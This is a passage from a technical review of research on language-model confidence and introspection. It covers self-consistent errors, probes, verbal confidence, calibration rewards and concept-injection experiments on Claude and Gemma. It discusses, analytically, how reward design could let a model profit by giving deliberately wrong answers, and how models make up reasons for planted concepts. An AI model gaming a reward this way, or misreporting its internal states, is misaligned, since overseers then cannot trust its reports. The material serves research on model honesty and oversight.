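Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ the number that give the particular answer a. If a model is wrong six times and five of those answers are the same, C is 20/30, or 0.67. With reasoning on, C rose in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of mathematics problems, so agreement is less likely to reveal a mistake. The rise persisted when Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, so it is not explained only by the remaining mistakes being on harder problems. Reasoning also made mistakes less common, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%.

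### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, which they call self-consistent errors. For each question, they took the model's answer at temperature 0 and drew fifteen more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all sixteen answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. They used a separate model, Llama 3.1 70B, to mark the answers against a reference, and its marks differed from a human's in 1 case out of 300.

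The low temperature makes the definition less strict than it sounds. Suppose a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and one other answer has the remaining 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 0.99, and the chance that all fifteen samples repeat it is 83%, compared with 21% at temperature 1. Some self-consistent errors would therefore show a little variation at a higher temperature.

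Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the mistakes. Larger models may know more and so guess less, but still learn the misconceptions in their training data. Tan and colleagues mention such misconceptions as a possible cause but leave the question open.

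These models date from 2024, but newer ones still repeat wrong answers. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three further samples, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Three samples are a much weaker test than fifteen, and these error counts are very small. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where agreement among its answers exceeded 0.8. Althoubi warns against reading that figure too precisely, because students on a graduate course collected the data without recording the model versions.

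To find out whether other detectors do better, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and dataset. One contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, in equal numbers and with equally many correct answers for comparison. They tried token probabilities, P(True), semantic entropy, and a probe on the model's own activations. The AUROCs below are averages over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both datasets:

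| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The set-up almost guarantees the collapse in semantic entropy's performance. The only errors in the test set are ones whose samples all agree, so their entropy is about as low as it can be, and some of the correct answers will vary more. The drop in the other rows is more informative. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a consistently wrong answer if the model gives its tokens a low probability, but in these tests they were little better than chance. The probes' performance fell less, so the activations do contain some sign of the error that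 sampling misses. However, a probe has to be trained on answers already marked as right or wrong, and it did worse when the training questions came from the other dataset.

### Adding a second model's activations

Self-consistent errors often differ between models. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore built a cross-model probe. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a separate probe on the verifier's activations. The final score combines the two probes:

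score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

They choose λ on held-out data. Unlike methods that sample answers from both models, the cross-model probe requires only one pass through the verifier. On self-consistent errors, it raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other dataset, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same one. These gains close a little more than half of the gap between the original probes' results on self-consistent errors and their results on inconsistent ones.

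The best verifiers were large. With Qwen2.5-7B answering science questions, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, depending on the model family, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. λ was 0.85 with Llama 3.1 70B and 1 with Qwen2.5-72B, so in the second case Qwen2.5-7B's activations contributed nothing to the score. The method was then using a larger model to check a smaller one's answers, rather than estimating a model's confidence from its own state. The developer of the largest model has no larger model to use this way.

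The 9.6% overlap doesn't mean that Llama had the right answer to the other 90.4%, since it may have been unsure or wrong in a different way. The overlap could be larger between models trained on more similar data. When both models have learned the same misconception, the verifier's activations will probably mark the wrong answer as a good one, and adding more models trained on the same text may not help. Correcting such an error requires evidence from outside the models, such as a reliable document, a calculation or a person who knows the answer.

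## Asking the model for its confidence

Repeated sampling requires several answers to every question. Showing the model its answer once and asking how likely the answer is to be right takes less computation. Researchers then use either the rating the model writes or the probability it gives to the word "true" as the measure of confidence.

### Verbal confidence and P(True)

A researcher can ask any model that returns text for verbal confidence, either together with the answer or in a separate prompt that contains the question and the answer. In their main prompt, Kumaran and colleagues had the model choose from ten phrases, from "No chance" for probabilities below 0.1 to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9.

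For P(True), the prompt shows the question and a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The researcher uses the probability that the model gives to "(A)" rather than its reply. That probability can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a written rating shows only the option the model chose. For example, if a model gives "90%" a probability of 0.6 and "50%" a probability of 0.4, it outputs "90%" every time at temperature 0. Like other methods that use token probabilities, P(True) doesn't work with most deployed models.

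Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested P(True) on Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Calibration became reasonably good when the prompt included twenty examples of answers marked true or false, though the examples helped less with ranking right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short. The models were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are by definition answers to which it gave a fair amount of probability.

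Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, without being shown a particular answer as they are for P(True). They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were correct. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853. A model can therefore learn to predict P(IK) for a given kind of question, but this ability transfers unevenly to other kinds.

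### When the model computes its rating

A model might assess how well its answer fits the question only when it is asked for a rating, at the end of the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues call this the just-in-time hypothesis. Under their alternative, cached retrieval, the model already evaluates the answer while producing it, and later positions retrieve the result when a rating is requested.

The attention mask makes it possible to test whether a model forms a confidence signal before it is asked for one. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt in which a line break follows the answer and the first mention of confidence comes after the line break. Activations at the line break can't depend on later text, so any confidence signal there must have formed without the request. The researchers compared this position with the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating,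 and used the position right after the line break as a control.

They started with steering, adding vectors to the activations to raise or lower the rating. The vectors came from the difference between trials with high and low ratings. They had the strongest effect at layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62 when added at the line break, and at layers 30 to 35 when added at the final colon. Steering had no effect at the control position or at the colon before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. This second null result is evidence against the idea that the model simply takes its rating from those probabilities.

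Steering shows that a position can influence the rating, but perhaps only because the added vector is strong. The patching experiment used the model's own activations instead. Kumaran and colleagues took trials with high ratings and replaced the vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, so that the model no longer had the answer to evaluate, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single position in a single layer. Restoring the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, with a peak at layer 25, while restoring the control position recovered almost none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. This was expected, because the model computes its output directly from the vector at that position.

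The transplants between trials, described earlier for a low-confidence donor, are evidence against the idea that the line break holds information about the answer's content, from which later layers work out a rating. Activations from a high-confidence trial also raised a low rating, and the effect was largest at layer 26. The donor trial had a different question and answer, so its content alone can't explain why the rating moved towards the donor's.

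### The route from answer to rating

To trace how the signal travels, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions. When they blocked attention from the final colon to the question and the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than when they blocked attention from the colon to the control position. The model therefore doesn't assess the answer from scratch at the colon. But blocking attention from the colon to the line break also had no effect, at least with the long prompt that lists all ten phrases. More than a hundred tokens lie between the colon and the line break, and the signal may pass through them.

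A repeat of the experiment used a much shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the path from the line break to the colon now changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect around layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that the line break gathers information from the answer and the colon later retrieves it.

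These percentages are not large. Roughly four ratings in five stayed the same with the path blocked, and Kumaran and colleagues call cached retrieval the dominant mechanism rather than the only one. The blocking experiments also rule out an assessment only at the final colon, not at the tokens between the line break and the colon, some of which belong to the request for a rating. An assessment at those tokens is less likely to be the full explanation, because the steering and patching results show a usable signal at the line break itself.

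The same position mattered in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and with ratings from 0 to 100. In Magistral, disrupting only the line break had little effect, apparently because the chain of reasoning before the answer also carries the signal.

### What the cached signal contains

Gemma's confidence ratings seem to reflect more than token probabilities, so a researcher who already has those probabilities may still learn something from the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues combined six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, which together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%, with the peak around layer 40. However, layer 40 comes well after the layers where steering and transplants at the line break worked best, so the probe may partly pick up information that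 the rating doesn't use. Probes could also read confidence from the control position, where the interventions had no effect.

Gemma thus computes its rating from the answer's tokens, but through an internal evaluation that exists before the model is prompted for a rating. The rating still predicts correctness slightly less well than the answer's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 on the same trivia questions. The evaluation contains information that token probabilities lack, but some of it has little to do with whether the answer is right.

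### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A confidence signal inside a model might affect only the confidence ratings it gives. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether such a signal also affects the choice between answering and abstaining. They turned 1,000 hard factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to answer all of them and got 63.7% right. They then gave it the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

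The probability GPT-4o assigned to its chosen option in the first round, after rescaling for calibration, predicted whether it would abstain in the second. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. It abstained on 66.5% of them under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as expected if high-confidence steering makes the model answer questions it would otherwise have abstained on. Using a statistical breakdown, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model maps a given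 confidence to a choice.

The 59-point swing is impressive, but it partly results from how the steering vector was built. The vector came from trials that differed in the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so it will push the model towards or away from abstaining more or less directly, whatever else it represents. The experiment therefore shows that this gap controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses a general sense of confidence to decide whether to abstain.

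In all four models the researchers analysed, the verbal confidence rating a model gave in a separate prompt predicted whether it would abstain, even after they controlled for token probabilities. The rating was, however, worse than those probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results are consistent with a separate evaluation that influences behaviour, but they are only correlational, because the researchers did not change the rating to see whether abstention changed too.

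The link between confidence and behaviour also depends on the prompt. When the researchers told Gemma to abstain below a stated confidence, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions. Models can evidently use a confidence signal to decide when to abstain, but a user can't assume that a particular model will do so under a given instruction.

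### Why the stated number can still be poor

Many models give nearly every answer a high confidence rating. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence rating below 0.5, and even wrong answers were mostly rated near the top of the scale. Ratings like these can't separate right answers from wrong ones well because most answers get nearly the same number.

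Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, measured an extreme case in which Gemma 3 4B rated 97.7% of its trivia answers at or near maximum confidence, although only 57.2% were right. The AUROC of these ratings was 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. A probe on its activations scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and position, and beat the ratings at every position tested. So the activations contained a good deal of information about correctness that the ratings didn't reflect.

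The probe learned from 2,000 questions whose answers Cacioli had marked, and the model's ratings had no such help, so comparing the two doesn't show that the model has an accurate confidence and fails to report it. Perhaps the activations contain the information needed for a good estimate, but only the probe combines it. Cacioli cites work by Miao and Ungar that fits this reading, in which the direction in activation space that tracks accuracy was at right angles to the one that drives the stated number. If so, a change in the first needn't affect the second.

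Not all small models rate their answers this badly. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct, and found an average AUROC of 0.702. Different prompts and questions may account for much of the difference from Cacioli's figure.

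Kim and Kang also studied what affects the stated confidence. They put an answer of their choice where the model's guess would normally go and had the model write only the probability. For trivia questions whose answers have several accepted spellings, they compared the reference answer with the first alternative on the dataset's list. Both were correct, but the model gave the reference answer 0.114 more confidence on average. It gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer from another model, so the choice between correct spellings had a larger average effect than correctness. When comparing correct and wrong answers, the model gave both the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer more in 22%.

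When a model had got a question wrong, it also rated its own wrong answer 0.044 higher than a different model's wrong answer, and about the same as the correct answer. The prompt didn't include the source of the answer being rated. The preference may come from the same evaluation that led the model to its wrong answer, in which case asking for a rating won't provide an independent check.

The measurement protocol matters even more when researchers compare stated confidence with token probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence, at 0.702, therefore looks clearly better than token probability with the bare question and clearly worse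 with the original prompt. This may explain some of the disagreement between studies about which signal predicts correctness best, and such claims are hard to interpret unless the paper gives the full prompt.

### Why squared error rewards honest numbers

If models don't state good numbers by themselves, developers can train them to. They need a score that the model can't improve by exaggerating. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states q. Squared error charges (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected cost is

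p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated probability, q. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. At p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 for stating 1.0, and 0.25 for stating 0.5.

Absolute error, another plausible penalty, doesn't work this way. It is |q − 1| for a right answer and q for a wrong one, so the expected penalty at p = 0.7 is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is 0.42 for stating 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so a model trained on this score would learn to round 0.7 up to 1.0. Absolute error is therefore not a proper scoring rule, unlike squared error, which is known as the Brier score in this use.

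*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fixed answer to a factual question is either right or wrong. The probability p therefore makes sense only relative to limited information. It is the share of right answers among all the cases that the model can't tell apart. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would minimise squared error by stating its overall accuracy every time. The squared-error rule rewards a model for honestly using whatever signal it has about whether an answer is right, and gives it an incentive to find a better signal, but doesn't provide one.

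### A reward for calibrated answers

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples responses and the training makes responses with a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer costs nothing extra if the model states it with certainty. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error from this reward:

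R = 1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

The first term prevents a model from earning a high reward by writing an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would get a perfect score under squared error alone. If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its probability truthfully.

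The result requires a scoring rule that limits the penalty for uncertainty. The logarithmic score, the other standard proper scoring rule, does not meet this requirement. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, this is about −0.07, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which gets exactly 0.

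Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their reward, RLCR, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, an AUROC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37, 0.50 and 63.0% for a model trained with the usual reward. A separate classifier of the same size, trained to judge the answers of the model trained with the usual reward, had a calibration error of 0.07.

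On six other sets of questions, the model's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.40 before any training. That is a large improvement, but the model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so its percentages can't be taken literally. When asked the same question repeatedly, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, so that the numbers added up to more than 1.

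The RLCR model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. To test how much this analysis matters, Damani and colleagues told the trained model to leave it out, and calibration error on the original task rose only to 0.09. When they asked the ordinary model to write such an analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the gain therefore comes from the reward, and prompting a model to analyze its uncertainty does not replace that training.

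### Teaching low confidence

Another approach is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate responses that already contain the desired confidence. Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one pass a confidence that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. He drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He preregistered the plan and the criteria for success.

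The plan failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the training set included only questions for which the most common answer was right. Nearly all of the remaining 1,107 questions had very high confidence targets, and the model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. The AUROC of its ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy dropped by 7.6 points.

Cacioli then restored the 893 questions he had excluded and retrained the model, and the AUROC on new questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its own target. He labels this second result exploratory because he chose the change after seeing the failure. The result also comes from a single training run on one small model.

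The rescued model used only two confidence values, 5% for about half of the questions and 95% for the rest. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those marked 5% were right 22.3%, so both values were about 17 or 18 points too extreme. The model's accuracy also remained 7.5 points below the original's. Part of the improvement in ranking may come from a change in which answers the model gives, though the control makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

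Although the paper's title refers to self-consistency, Cacioli's targets are based on whether the samples are correct, not whether they agree. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, agreement is 100% but the target is 5%. The training therefore needs an outside source of correct answers, and it teaches the model to estimate how often it is right rather than how often it repeats an answer. This is an advantage for users, because a model trained this way could in principle state low confidence in an error that it repeats in every sample. The AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli reports for the ten samples themselves is not very informative, because that score counts correct samples and so already uses the answer key.

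Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with reinforcement learning. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, calibration error fell but AUROC didn't improve. The model had moved its ratings between a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

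The cause is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually outputs. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the value cᵢ, uᵢ the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all the values the model might state. The push that training gives to cᵢ is

πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model can state either 95% or 30%. The expected squared errors are 0.63 and 0.21, so 30% is much better. If the model already states 30% a fifth of the time, the training push towards it is about 0.068. If the model states it only once in a hundred times, the push is about 0.004, roughly sixteen times weaker, even though 30% is still better by the same margin.

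Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which they call CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses to each question and set a target halfway between the share of correct responses and the correctness of the individual response:

target = 0.5 × (share correct) + 0.5 × (1 if this response is correct, 0 if not)

For a question the model gets right 70% of the time, correct responses get a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35, so the average target is still 0.7. About 61% of the targets are 0 or 1, because the model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time. Training therefore samples equally many responses for each target value, to prevent the clustering at two extremes that Cacioli's model showed. The model trains on the reasoning, answer and confidence of correct responses, but only on the confidence of wrong ones. This avoids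 the choice Cacioli faced between teaching wrong answers and having no examples of low confidence.

The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems, the subject of the training, and eight sets of other questions.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
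| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The combination did best on every measure, and accuracy didn't suffer. Wang and colleagues also found improvements in AUROC and calibration with four other forms of reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar questions, however, CalibSFT alone made the ranking worse compared with no training, even though it nearly halved calibration error. The model had apparently learned to state lower confidence in general without learning which of its answers were more likely to be wrong. Even the combination reached an AUROC of only 0.713 on these questions, about the same as Gemma 3 27B on trivia with no confidence training of this kind, although the questions differ too much for a close comparison.

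## Reporting a concept planted in the activations

A developer can check a model's stated confidence against an answer key, but there is no answer key for a claim about its activations, such as "I was thinking about bread". Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can write a convincing description of an inner state whether or not their activations contain it. Follow-up questions don't settle whether the description is true, because models can make up those answers too.

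*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing the state in advance. In experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025, Lindsey adds a vector representing a known concept to a model's activations and asks the model what it detects. He calls the method concept injection. The prompt is the same with and without the vector, so any systematic difference between the replies must come from the injection.

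### The vector, the question and the four criteria

To make a vector for bread, Lindsey gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread", which leaves roughly what is specific to the concept:

v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

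During the test, he adds this vector to the activations h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α scales the injected vector. The injection starts at the line break before the question and continues to the end of the reply. Lindsey notes that such a vector may also carry meanings he didn't intend.

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

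Lindsey sets four criteria for calling a reply introspective. First, it must be accurate. Second, it must be grounded, which means it would change if the state changed. A model that describes itself as a transformer is accurate, but its reply isn't grounded because it learned the sentence in training. The third criterion, internality, requires the state to influence the reply from inside the model, rather than through text the model has already written. A model that infers an injection from three odd sentences it has just written about bread doesn't meet this criterion. These three criteria describe a fairly modest form of introspection, in which a self-report is accurate because the state caused it by an internal route.

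The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register a fact about its state before putting that fact into words. Suppose a vector only makes the word "love" more likely. Asked what it is thinking about, the model could write "I am thinking about" and then "love" without first registering anything about its state. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether there is an injected thought at all, because a vector that makes "bread" more likely doesn't by itself make "yes" more likely. He regards this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have shown that such a representation exists.

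### How often Claude models succeed

Lindsey tested nine production versions of Anthropic's Claude with vectors for 50 random words. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to have detected a concept before mentioning the word, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best vector strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. Among the other models, success was not clearly related to general ability.

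The production models never falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. This result is needed to interpret the 20% detection rate, because a model that always answers "yes" would detect every injection. However, zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3%. If somebody tampered with one conversation in a hundred, a model with 20% detection and 3% false alarms would be right in only about 6% of its reports of tampering.

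How the model fails depends on the strength and layer of the injection. When the injection is weak, the model usually denies detecting it, though the denial sometimes shows the vector's influence. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the model talks about the concept without recognising an injection, or its text becomes garbled. With injections in late layers, it sometimes denies an injection, writes the injected word by accident and then corrects itself. This reply fails the internality criterion, because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

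Lindsey also tested simpler explanations for Opus 4.1's reports. If the vectors just made "yes" more likely, they should also have changed the answers to unrelated questions whose answer is no, but they didn't. If the model claimed a detection only so that it could mention the injected concept, then inviting it to talk about any concept when it detected nothing should have lowered the detection rate, but the rate was still 18%. Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors. They had to be as large as a concept vector at strength 8, rather than 2, to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

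The results depend heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept. He ran all these tests before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover later Claude models.

### Checking an output against an earlier state

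Lindsey's prefill experiment tests whether a model uses its earlier activations when it hasn't been asked to look for an injection. Some services let a user prefill, or write part of, the model's reply. Lindsey shows the model a sentence, asks which word comes to mind, and prefills the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

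He then repeats the conversation and adds the vector for bread to the activations on the sentence's tokens, which come before the prefilled word. The transcript is the same, but Opus 4.1 now often accepts "bread" as intended and makes up a reason why it came to mind. In one case, the reason was so strange that the model withdrew it.

Over 50 pairs of sentences and prefilled words, injecting the matching concept reduced how often Opus 4.1 disowned the word, most strongly at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. The reduction was larger than with the vector for an unrelated word, so disturbing the activations doesn't explain it alone. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, while the model was reading the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, so the injection hadn't just overwritten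 the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other models showed a smaller one.

A model could answer the follow-up question by working out from the sentence whether "bread" was a likely reply, or by retrieving its activations from just before the word to check what it had predicted. Lindsey favours the second explanation, though he allows for a range of possibilities in between. I think the experiment establishes that the model's answer depends on earlier activations that the text alone doesn't determine. It is less clear that those activations represent an intention to say "bread". The vector may instead make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word fits it better.

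On either reading, the model compares an output with an earlier state, so the result is only as reliable as that state. A planted concept makes the model accept a word it would never have written. This check would probably also miss a plausible substitution. In the Australia example, if a user fills in "Canberra", which had a probability of 0.3, the word fits the earlier activations reasonably well even though the model didn't choose it.

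### Why models deny injections by default

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) used 500 concepts to look for the components behind detection in Gemma 3 27B. It used transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break part of a layer's computation into many small features. Some features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, push the reply towards "No" and are most active when no concept has been injected. Just after the injection layer, other features called "evidence carriers" become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Each carrier responds to particular directions and contributes only a little, but there are hundreds of thousands of them. When they suppress the gates enough, the model stops answering "No" by default.

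To test this account, Macar and colleagues set the gates back to their no-injection values during trials with an injection, and the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore explain a good part of the behaviour but not all of it.

The default denial may come partly from training models to refuse requests. In many chat models, a single direction in the activations controls refusals. Removing it from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a fairly low injection strength, but also raised false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it on every trial. This raised detection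 of concepts not used in training by about 75 percentage points, with no false positives.

But training also helps models detect injections. Before any chat training, Gemma reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in about 40% of trials with one, so its reports didn't indicate whether a concept had been injected. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training, began to distinguish the two cases only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Lindsey likewise found no useful detection in Claude models without chat training. Models miss many injections because they habitually deny inner states, but a "yes" is informative only because they answer "no" by default.

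### Gate heads and router heads

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a task that needs no second model to judge the replies. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to output the label of the affected token or "none". They score only the first output token, so the model can't use its own reply as evidence. They use digits, letters and number words as labels, both in their usual order and shuffled. The table shows averages over the three kinds of label.

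| Model | Right position, ordered labels | Right position, shuffled labels | "None" when nothing was injected, ordered labels | "None" when nothing was injected, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 58.6% | 50.4% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 31.0% | 86.7% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.9% | 53.0% | 96.7% | 78.9% |

Guessing at random among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three models could locate injections to some extent. These figures are favourable, though, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a preliminary round. The results depend heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama answered "none" in only 13.3% of the trials without an injection, so it usually reported a change that hadn't happened.

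The researchers then looked at attention heads, the units within a layer that each retrieve information from earlier positions. In the middle layers, they identified a group of 32 "gate heads", about 3% to 4% of the total, that affects whether the model reports any position. When they copied these heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported a position more often. Copying in the other direction led to more "none" answers. In a later layer, they found one or two "router heads" that help select the position. When they made the router heads attend to a different token, the new position became the most frequent answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

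Zou and colleagues also combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The model usually reported the position that matched the router-head outputs. When they reset the gate heads to their no-injection state, the model mostly stopped reporting positions, even though the router heads still supplied one. So partly separate components determine whether the model reports a change and which position it reports.

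Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no attention head that was critical for detection, and removing whole attention layers had little effect. The two results may be compatible. In the ten-token task, the injection comes before the answering position, so attention has to carry the information there. In Lindsey's set-up, the vector is also present at the answering position, so later layers can respond to it without attention. The gate features and gate heads also come from different models and methods, and nobody has shown that they belong to the same mechanism.

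### Detecting a change without identifying it

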